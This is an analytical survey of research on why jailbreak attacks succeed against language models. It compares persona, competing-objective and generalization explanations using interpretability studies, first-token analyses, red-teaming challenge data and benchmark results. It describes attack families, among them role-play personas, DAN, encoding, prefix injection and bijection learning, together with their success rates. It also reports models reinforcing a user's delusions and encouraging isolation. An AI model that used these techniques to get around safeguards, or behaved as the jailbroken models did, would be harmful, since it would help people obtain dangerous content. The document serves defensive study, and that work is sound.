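In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compared jailbreak prompts with harmless prompts in eight models, including three base models, such as GPT-J, that had no training to refuse. The two kinds of prompt formed distinct groups, with similar patterns across models. Base models have no trained refusal to overcome, so the separation must at least partly reflect how jailbreak prompts differ as text. Kadali and Papalexakis warn that a layer where the groups separate clearly does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

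They also tried skipping the layers with the strongest jailbreak signal in a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose safety behaviour had already been removed. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. Skipping layers may be a useful defence, but in such a model it could block attempts by disrupting how the model handles the prompt rather than by restoring a decision to refuse.

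### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can fail to refuse because it doesn't register that a request is harmful, or because it registers the harm and answers anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to tell these failures apart, using Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

The chat format adds a few tokens after the user's message to mark where the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last of these added tokens. Activations at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model had wrongly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Activations at the last added token grouped mainly by whether the model refused.

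This was a correlation, so the researchers designed a test in which harmfulness and refusal would lead to opposite answers. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No". The two directions therefore have different effects, although either could make a model refuse a harmless request in ordinary use.

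Zhao and colleagues then gave each prompt a harmfulness score, averaged over the model's L layers:

score = (1/L) Σ [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)].

Here h is the prompt's activation at the end of the request, and each μ is the average activation for known harmful or harmless requests at that layer. A positive score means the prompt is closer to the harmful group. The table shows the percentage of successful jailbreaks with a positive score.

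| Technique | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense suffix | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Persuasion | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| Prompt template | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |

Nonsense suffixes almost always left the harmfulness score positive, so on these models they probably work by affecting what happens after the model detects harm. Results for templates and persuasive rewordings varied by model. On Llama 2, the score was always positive for successful templates but was positive less than half the time for persuasive rewordings. On Qwen2, it was positive more often for persuasive rewordings than for templates.

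These percentages include only the prompts that worked on each model, so the columns may describe different sets of prompts. The cut-off at zero is a convention, and Zhao and colleagues note that the best value may lie elsewhere. Persuasion also rewrites the request, which may make it less clearly harmful to any reader. The main limitation is that the comparison of jailbreaks is correlational. The researchers did not raise the harmfulness score during a jailbreak to see whether the model would then refuse.

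Ball and colleagues found a similarly weak connection using a different measure. Most of the effective jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness measured in the model's activations, but the size of the reduction didn't predict success. Prompts that hide the request among poems or other unrelated tasks tended to reduce it most, yet on Vicuna 13B the prompts with poems succeeded only 33% of the time. On Qwen1.5, a prompt with an evil character succeeded 97% of the time with a smaller reduction. The measure may combine harmfulness and refusal because they took it at the end of the user's message, but they reached similar conclusions when they averaged over the whole prompt.

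A positive harmfulness score could result from either of Wei and colleagues' two failures. It is expected under competing objectives, but Ball and colleagues point out that it could also occur under mismatched generalization, if the model recognises the harm but the unfamiliar prompt doesn't trigger refusal. Weakening the model's tendency to follow the prompt's instructions would help distinguish the two, because refusal should return only under competing objectives.

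As a first attempt, Ball and colleagues constructed a helpfulness direction in Vicuna 13B. Measured helpfulness tended to be weak when harmfulness was strong, but they could not establish how jailbreak prompts change the balance between the two.

### How far a character moves a model

The best internal evidence for persona selection comes from directions in a model's activations that represent character traits. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to find these directions by comparing activations when a model displays a trait with activations when it doesn't. The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, mainly with evil, flattery and making up facts. Steering along the "evil" direction made a model talk about unethical acts.

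They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions given before a conversation, from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The corresponding direction became active before the model began its reply and predicted whether the reply would show the trait. However, these prompts asked for the trait directly. Anthropic's account mentions jailbreaks as a possible cause of personality shifts but does not compare jailbreak families.

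*The Assistant Axis* did test jailbreaks, on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Its researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and also recorded its ordinary replies. They defined the axis as

v = average activation as the Assistant − average activation across the roles.

A model's position along v shows how closely its current state resembles the default Assistant. Roles such as reviewer and consultant lie near the Assistant end, and roles such as bard and leviathan lie far from it.

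Each of the 1,100 jailbreaks combined a harmful question with a persona likely to help with it, such as an extremist asked about sabotage. Depending on the model, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers, while steering away increased them slightly until strong steering began to damage the text.

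The researchers also tried a gentler intervention, called activation capping, on the Qwen and Llama models. It leaves the activation h alone if its position along the axis is at least τ, and otherwise moves it up to that level:

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

With τ near the Assistant's typical position, this reduced harmful answers by almost 60% without lowering scores on four tests of general ability.

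These interventions support the claim that the model's position along the axis contributes to persona jailbreaks. They also complicate the idea that one speaker complies and another refuses. With capping, Qwen still agreed to play an information broker who dealt in insider trading, but it refused the user's requests or suggested ethical alternatives. Steering towards the Assistant also usually produced a harmless answer instead of a refusal. The axis may therefore represent caution as well as who is speaking.

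Distance from the Assistant also doesn't determine how a character behaves. In another experiment, a model answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles, then received a harmful question. Its position along the axis during the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful second answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Persona selection predicts this difference if it means adopting a particular character, not just departing from the Assistant.

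The main gap in these tests is that they didn't compare persona prompts with other jailbreaks. If steering towards the Assistant also stopped encoded requests or prompts that dictate how the reply begins, the result might reflect a general increase in caution. If it stopped only persona prompts, that would be much stronger evidence that they have a separate mechanism.

### Do prompts without a character move the model too?

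Ordinary conversations can move a model away from the Assistant without assigning it a character. *The Assistant Axis* includes simulated conversations on four subjects, with up to 15 exchanges each. The model stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position.

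In some of the longer examples, the drift coincided with serious failures. In one conversation Qwen reinforced a user's delusions about AI consciousness, and in another it encouraged a distressed user to withdraw from other people. When the researchers replayed these conversations with capping, the replies became more careful. The examples show that a different persona can emerge without being named in the prompt, although they were not jailbreaks, because the users were not trying to get a forbidden request answered.

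The same experiments give a reason to doubt that every jailbreak works this way. Requests for explanations and practical instructions tended to keep a model near the Assistant or bring it back. After the insider-trading prompt, a series of such requests moved Qwen back into the Assistant's usual range, where it refused a harmful question in half of the runs. Many forbidden requests are also requests for instructions, so an encoded one that assigns the model no character might leave it close to the Assistant. If that jailbreak succeeded, it would be hard to attribute its success to a change of persona.

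Nobody appears to have measured this for encoded jailbreaks. A direct test would record a model's position along the axis when it answers an encoded harmful request, when it refuses the same request in plain English, and when it responds to harmless requests in both forms. If only successful jailbreaks moved the model away from the Assistant, researchers could cap its position and check whether refusal returned. If the encoding moved the model equally far on harmless requests, the shift might only reflect the unusual text. If the model answered the encoded harmful request from the Assistant's usual position, that would count against persona selection, at least as far as this axis can measure it.

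Translated requests are a related case, since they also have no assigned character. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed a direction from five non-Assistant roles to the Assistant for each language. Its average length was 17.5 in languages with plenty of training text and 8.9 in languages with little. Its average cosine similarity to the English direction was 0.92 in the first group and 0.71 in the second.

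Inside the model, the Assistant is therefore less distinct from those five roles in languages with little training text. The model might leave the Assistant role more easily in those languages, and persona selection could then explain why translation sometimes works. But the shorter direction could also mean the model plays all roles less convincingly in those languages. The result also fits mismatched generalization, if the training that shaped the Assistant was mostly in English and only partly carried over to other languages. To connect the shorter direction to jailbreaks, researchers would need to show that refusal fails more often where the Assistant is less distinct, even among languages the model understands equally well.

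### Different routes to a harmful opening

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, compared techniques across models using the probabilities of the reply's first token. They did not measure activations, so their results describe what a prompt makes likely, not the internal process behind it. They tested Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B on 100 harmful requests, both in plain form and under nine transformations, including role-play, encoding, translation into Classical Chinese, prescribed openings and rules against refusing.

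For every prompt, the researchers took the 100 most likely first tokens, forced the model to begin with each one, and sampled 100 continuations. The risk of a first token is the share of its continuations that a judge classified as attempts to comply. The judge, itself a Qwen 3.8 model, counted even vague or incorrect attempts as successes.

Forcing the first token is an intervention, and it often changed the outcome even without a jailbreak. Zhou and Wang looked at plain requests whose most likely first token never led to a harmful continuation in their samples. For 68% of these requests on Gemma 4, 53% on Gemma 3 and 34% on Qwen, at least one other token among the 100 most likely led to a harmful continuation at least half the time. A refusal can therefore depend on which token the model starts with, which fits Wei and colleagues' explanation of prescribed openings.

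The researchers then looked at jailbreak prompts whose likeliest opening led to harm at least half the time, and compared each opening with those for the plain request. They distinguish three routes:

- Pre-existing risk: the opening was among the plain request's 100 likeliest and already led to harm at least half the time.
- Conditional activation: the opening was among the 100 likeliest but led to harm less than half the time there.
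- Candidate replacement: the opening was not among the 100 likeliest.

| Model | Risky openings, out of 900 | Pre-existing risk | Conditional activation | Candidate replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 416 | 18.8% | 38.2% | 43.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 209 | 13.4% | 11.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 67 | 10.4% | 56.7% | 32.8% |

The most common route differed between models. On Gemma 4, successful prompts mostly introduced openings that had been unlikely, while on Qwen they more often made an ordinary opening lead to harmful content (conditional activation). The Qwen figures come from only 67 cases. If we treat these as independent, the 95% interval for Qwen's conditional activation rate is about 45% to 68%, still far above Gemma 4's 11%.

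The routes don't correspond to the three explanations. A prompt that requires a particular opening will often replace the candidates, but a character with an unusual way of speaking or a request for an answer in code may also replace them. Zhou and Wang call the routes mechanisms, but they also state that the classification is observational and doesn't identify a unique cause.

The pooled figures could also differ because different transformations succeeded on each model, even if each transformation works the same way on all of them. For example, if one transformation always replaces the candidates and another always activates an existing candidate, a model vulnerable to the first would show mostly replacement, and a model vulnerable to the second would show mostly activation.

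This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the same two transformations, rewriting the request in an academic style and putting it in the past tense, were the riskiest on all three models. On Gemma 4, their likeliest openings had average risks of 63% and 58%. Over 100 requests each, that comes to about 121 of the 209 harmful openings we would expect from all nine transformations. But without a separate count of routes for each transformation, we can't tell how much of the difference between models remains when the technique is the same.

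### A label for a prompt and a model

A mechanism label needs to specify the model, because a technique that succeeds on several models may exploit a different failure in each. Every template that worked on Llama 2 left the harmfulness score positive, but nearly half of those that worked on Qwen2 did not. A label such as "the model recognised the harm but did not refuse" could therefore be right for one model and wrong for the other.

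Jailbreak success also varies by model. Among Zhou and Wang's nine transformations, the role-play prompt AIM had the third-highest risk on Gemma 3 and the lowest on Gemma 4. Base64 ranked eighth in risk on Gemma 3 and third on Qwen. This fits Chang and colleagues' earlier finding that separately pretrained models can fail on different prompts even when trained on the same data.

Some findings do carry over between models. Ball and colleagues found transferable jailbreak vectors in all four models they studied, and *The Assistant Axis* found a similar axis in all three of its models. The weakening of refusal may be fairly general, while how a prompt causes it depends more on the model. A label can reasonably cover several models if researchers have tested the same intervention on each and obtained the same result.

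Classifying each pair of prompt and model may still be too broad. Zhou and Wang assigned a route to each combination of model, transformation and request, so one prompt could work by different routes on different requests. An entry for DAN could then name a model and give how often, among successful attempts on it, the harmfulness score stayed positive, and how often capping the model's position along the Assistant Axis stopped the harmful answer.

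## Can labelled collections decide between the explanations?

Counting the labels in a collection takes much less work than testing each prompt on each model, and the counts suggest a simple argument. Most shared jailbreak prompts give the model a role. Role-play and simulating another AI make up 80% of Yu and colleagues' collection, and 90% of Liu and colleagues' prompts use character role play. Since people keep sharing what works, a change of character must be what makes most jailbreaks succeed, so persona selection explains most of them.

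This argument is flawed because a technique can be common and still contribute little to success. Suppose 80 of 100 shared prompts assign a role, and each prompt succeeds on 60% of requests. If those 80 would still succeed on 55% without their roles, the roles account for only 0.8 × 5 = 4 percentage points of the collection's 60% success rate, or one-fifteenth of it.

### What shapes the counts

Some labels already assume the explanation that counting them is supposed to test. *Guarding the Guardrails* defines its encoding and obfuscation family as ways of making a request unlike the data used in safety training, and identifies this with mismatched generalization. It equates its goal-conflict family with competing objectives. A count of these families shows how often coders saw features that the researchers associate with each explanation, but it doesn't show how often the explanation was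 right.

Moving one technique between families can also change which explanation a collection seems to support. Liu and colleagues classify assumed responsibility, which encourages the model to answer on its own judgment, as a form of pretending. *Guarding the Guardrails* puts a nearly identical technique under goal conflict, the family linked to competing objectives. Liu and colleagues found assumed responsibility in 62 of their 78 prompts and character role play in 70, so under the later scheme goal conflict would be almost as common in their collection as role play.

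A technique's popularity partly reflects who posts and what they find easy to write. In the data that Shen and colleagues collected, 632 of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts did so only once. Another 28 accounts shared about nine prompts each over more than 100 days, for a total of roughly 250 prompts, or 18% of the collection. A few people's habits can therefore shift the totals, even before others copy their prompts. Anyone can assign a role in a sentence of ordinary language, while a code takes more effort and works only if the model can read it. Role-play could be the most common technique for this reason alone. Collections mostly omit failed prompts, so they can't show whether role-play works more often than the alternatives.

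Developers also respond to prompts that become well known. Between the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, the average success rate of prompts from Shen and colleagues' 11 large communities fell from 68.5% to 10.3%. The rate for 129 prompts sampled from smaller communities fell less, from 64.4% to 16.2%, and three of them still succeeded more than 80% of the time. OpenAI had probably just blocked more of the better-known prompts, but someone who had only the November figures might conclude that those families exploit a minor weakness.

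A technique's success rate also depends on how the prompt carries it out. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* examines bijection learning, an attack that teaches a model an invented code through examples and then sends the request in that code. The researchers tried 36 versions of the attack on the small model Mistral-7B, using the same 100 requests each time. The best version succeeded on 81% of the requests, and the average was 16%.

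The versions differ in the number of examples and in how many of the alphabet's 26 letters the code leaves unchanged. The six strongest versions leave all 26 unchanged, so they encode nothing. They averaged 66%, while the 30 versions that changed letters averaged 6%. Anyone who labelled all 36 as encoding would credit encoding with successes that didn't depend on it, as would a researcher who reported only the best version.

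### The Italian red-teaming challenge

*Guarding the Guardrails* avoids some of these problems because its researchers recorded failed attacks as well as successful ones. They gave 48 students on a master's course at Sapienza University of Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They then labelled the 1,364 resulting dialogues by hand, allowing several labels per dialogue.

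| Family | Dialogues | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Automatic attacks | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
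| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

The last two rows are categories outside the seven families. "Automatic attacks" are trigger texts that earlier researchers found by computer search. "Data poisoning" here means planting material in the conversation, such as false premises, examples of compliance, or requests that gradually become more harmful. The term usually means corrupting a model's training data.

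The impersonation and fiction family appeared in 51.0% of dialogues, and goal conflict appeared in 45.7%. If the first stood for persona selection and the second for competing objectives, the two explanations would almost tie. The families also overlap. Together they have 1,320 labels, but only 1,254 dialogues used any technique, so at least 66 dialogues must have both.

The success rates add little support for persona selection. Dialogues with impersonation or fiction succeeded 15.1% of the time, and the rest succeeded 12.0% of the time. At the lower rate, the 696 dialogues with impersonation or fiction would have produced about 83 successes instead of 105. The difference of about 22 is 12% of all 185 successes, although 57% of the successes involved impersonation or fiction. If we treat the dialogues as independent, chance would produce a difference in rates this large about one time in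 eleven.

The gap between the highest family, data poisoning, and the lowest, encoding, is wider but still weak evidence. For two families chosen in advance, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 25. But seven families make 21 pairs, so it isn't surprising that one pair differs this much.

Encoding's low rate may also depend on how the coders classified trigger phrases. The taxonomy lists short trigger phrases under encoding, but puts dialogues that relied mainly on computer-discovered triggers in the automatic category. Trigger phrases used alone succeeded in 12 of 41 dialogues. If the coders counted these dialogues as encoding, they account for 12 of its 13 successes, and the other 98 encoding dialogues succeeded only once. If the coders didn't, adding them would raise encoding's rate from 9.4% to 13.9%, about the average for the whole challenge.

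Success rates also vary widely within the goal conflict family. Prefix injection, which includes demanding a particular opening for the reply, succeeded in 19 dialogues, or 31.1% of those that used it. The other techniques in the family succeeded about 10% of the time. DAN, which the researchers classify as a mixture of fictional framing and goal conflict, succeeded in 7 of 22 dialogues. Its successes count for both families, so they aren't evidence for one explanation over the other.

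The tasks limit what these rates can show about refusal. In three of the nine, students had to make the model break an arbitrary system-prompt rule, or reveal a hidden word or the system prompt. When the researchers excluded these tasks for a later test, 91 of the 185 successes remained. About half of the successes therefore came from tasks that set one instruction against another, not from requests that safety training teaches a model to refuse. The arbitrary-rule task alone had a success rate of 48%, so any family that students used more often on that task would look stronger. Another task was to make the model state falsehoods, and planting a false premise is an obvious way to do that.

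### The MLCommons results

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* has a more controlled design. It tested eight open-weight systems on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, both plainly worded and with jailbreak techniques added. The published results cover 11 attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with the techniques added.

This average hides a large difference between smaller and larger systems. The increase averaged about 21 points for the three smaller systems, so it must have averaged close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger systems (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked than when given the plain requests.

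Role-play and templates produced the most unsafe answers, at 35.7%. Wrappers and schemas, which put a request into a structured format, came next at 32.8%. Encoding, direct commands to override the rules, and two kinds of small wording changes fell between 12.0% and 14.9%. The role-play result fits persona selection, but wrappers did nearly as well, and a structured format doesn't have to assign a character.

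The method for choosing attacks also affects the ranking. MLCommons tried several documented settings for each attack on about 15 practice requests and three models, then kept the settings that succeeded most. The 35.7% figure therefore applies to the strongest role-play settings MLCommons found, not to role-play in general. One of the three models, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the eight systems in the final test, so the test may exaggerate that model's vulnerability. The 11 attacks cover seven categories, so at least three categories depend on a single attack.

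The benchmark's judge makes the rates harder to interpret. On responses that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. By the formula for judge errors, it should then report

0.836 × α + 0.379 × (1 − α),

where α is the true share of unsafe answers. This is at least 37.9%, even if every answer is safe. Yet the overall rates and the rate for every attack category are lower than that. The judge must have raised fewer false alarms in the benchmark than on the labelled responses, so its published error rates can't be used to correct the results.

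The judge's errors may also differ between jailbreak techniques. The labelled responses included no examples of two attacks that MLCommons added later. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each technique. They cite a judge that counted some responses containing only an end marker or a placeholder as harmful.

The scoring rule could favour role-play even if the judge applied it perfectly. For most kinds of harm, an answer counts as unsafe if it gives usable help or treats the harmful act as acceptable. An answer in which a character praises a crime without explaining how to commit it could therefore count as a successful jailbreak, while an encoded request has no comparable advantage.

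MLCommons offers several explanations for why some systems appeared safer under attack. The systems may have failed to understand or follow the altered prompts, the judge may have failed to decode their answers, or the systems may have recognised a jailbreak by its form and refused. The results don't show which explanation is right. Chance may also contribute, since each system's baseline comes from 264 answers, and a baseline rate of 11% has a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

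### How each explanation absorbs the results

All three explanations can accommodate the main findings of both studies:

| Result | Persona selection | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning had the highest rate of the seven Italian families | earlier messages suggest an Assistant who complies | the model tends to continue a conversation in the same direction | safety training included few gradual conversations |
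| Encoding had the lowest rate | the code suggests no compliant character | the code adds little pressure to comply | the model could not read the code, or training had covered it |
| Role-play led the MLCommons ranking | the new character complies | the role comes with instructions that oppose refusal | safety training covered few such scripts |
| Wrappers did nearly as well | the format suggests a different kind of writer | the required format leaves little room for a refusal | the format is unfamiliar |
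| Three large systems were safer under attack | training taught the Assistant to distrust such prompts | training made refusal outweigh the instructions | training now covers such prompts |

Although each entry is plausible and some may be true, the explanations could have fit the opposite results just as easily. If encoding had come first, that would have been an obvious success for mismatched generalization, and a defender of persona selection could have said that codes suggest secretive characters. If role-play had come last, defenders of all three explanations could have attributed this to safety training.

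This flexibility weakens the evidence. By Bayes' rule, a result that is equally likely under two explanations does not change the odds between them. An explanation compatible with every ranking of techniques has to spread its probability over all of them, so no particular ranking can support it much.

### When labels can count as evidence

A defender of labelled collections can reply that these problems come from using labels after the results are known. Each explanation implies that some features of a prompt's text matter more than others. If coders assign the labels without knowing which prompts succeeded, and researchers commit to their predictions before testing, the labels can support or undermine an explanation.

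This reply is right for technique labels such as "assigns a lawless character", but not for mechanism labels, which already assert the conclusion.

Hiding the outcome from coders is easy, but they may struggle to agree on labels without it. *Guarding the Guardrails* gave GPT-5 the 91 successful dialogues without the model's final response and asked which techniques were likely to produce compliance. Even with the taxonomy in its instructions, GPT-5 named on average only 26% of the families that human coders had assigned. GPT-5 had to pick the techniques likely to work, while the coders labelled the techniques present, so this figure doesn't directly measure agreement. But it suggests that judgments about which technique matters are a poor basis for labels, and that coders should record every technique they can see.

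Committing to a prediction before the test fixes the probabilities used in Bayes' rule. Suppose a defender of persona selection gives a 90% chance that replacing a lawless character with a harmless one will at least halve a prompt's success rate, and a defender of competing objectives gives 20%. If that happens, the odds move towards persona selection by a factor of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The odds would stay the same if both waited for the result and then said they would have expected it.

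The table lists predictions that follow from simple versions of the three explanations, not results. The first three rows concern a model after it has been trained to refuse harmful role-play, and the last three concern changes to a prompt that already works on an unchanged model.

| Test | Persona selection | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training: a new lawless character in an unfamiliar format | refuses, because the Assistant now declines such parts | refuses unless the new instructions are stronger | complies more often than with familiar scripts |
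| After training: the same rules and prescribed opening, with no character | complies about as often as before | refuses more often than before | refuses only as far as the text resembles the training examples |
| After training: a harmless request in a familiar role-play script | answers in character | follows the instructions | may refuse, if the model learned to react to the wording |
| A harmless character replaces the lawless one | success falls sharply | little change | little change if both scripts are equally unfamiliar |
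| The lawless character stays, but the rules and prescribed opening go | little change | success falls sharply | little change if both scripts are equally unfamiliar |
| A new but readable format, with no character or added demands | little change | little change | success rises |

Two earlier results resemble the first rows. Role-play largely failed on Claude v1.3, while encoding and other techniques still worked. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused harmless arithmetic inside a blocked prompt. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published exactly what it changed, and nobody had stated predictions beforehand. Researchers who train an open model could control the training examples and choose the test prompts from a labelled collection.

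A defence can succeed without helping to separate the explanations. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to refuse a harmful request in jailbreak form just as it refuses the plain version. The training uses 100 pairs of requests, and the test 100 different requests in the same format. An improvement on that test is compatible with all three explanations, because the model has already seen jailbreaks of that kind. Testing predictions about how far refusal spreads requires prompts that use other techniques, and labels help in choosing them.

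The training method may also matter. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares two versions of this approach. Both made models significantly safer, but one stopped far fewer jailbreaks and sometimes left the model slightly more helpful. The researchers speculate that this version taught the model to detect unsafe prompts narrowly, with few false alarms but more misses. If a model trained against role-play learned such a detector, it would let new characters through. People running the test might wrongly count this as evidence against persona selection, so they should repeat it with more than one training method.

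Apparently no published test replaces a lawless character with a harmless one while keeping everything else the same. Yu and colleagues came close when they removed the words stressing a character's immorality, which nearly halved the success rate. A proper swap would keep the prompt's length, rules and prescribed opening. It would also address the rules to the model instead of presenting them as the character's traits, since a character who never refuses is no longer harmless. An angel and a demon would make a suitable pair, because they were about equally far from the Assistant in internal measurements.

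The swap tests what makes the model comply, not whether it recognises the harm. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a study in which models complied during role-play even though they acknowledged the risks in their reasoning. Researchers should therefore record the model's judgment of the request as well as its answer. If the model recognises the harm with both characters but complies only when the character is lawless, a failure to recognise the harm can't explain the difference.

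The character and the rules may depend on each other, or either may be enough without the other, so researchers should also test a version that changes both.
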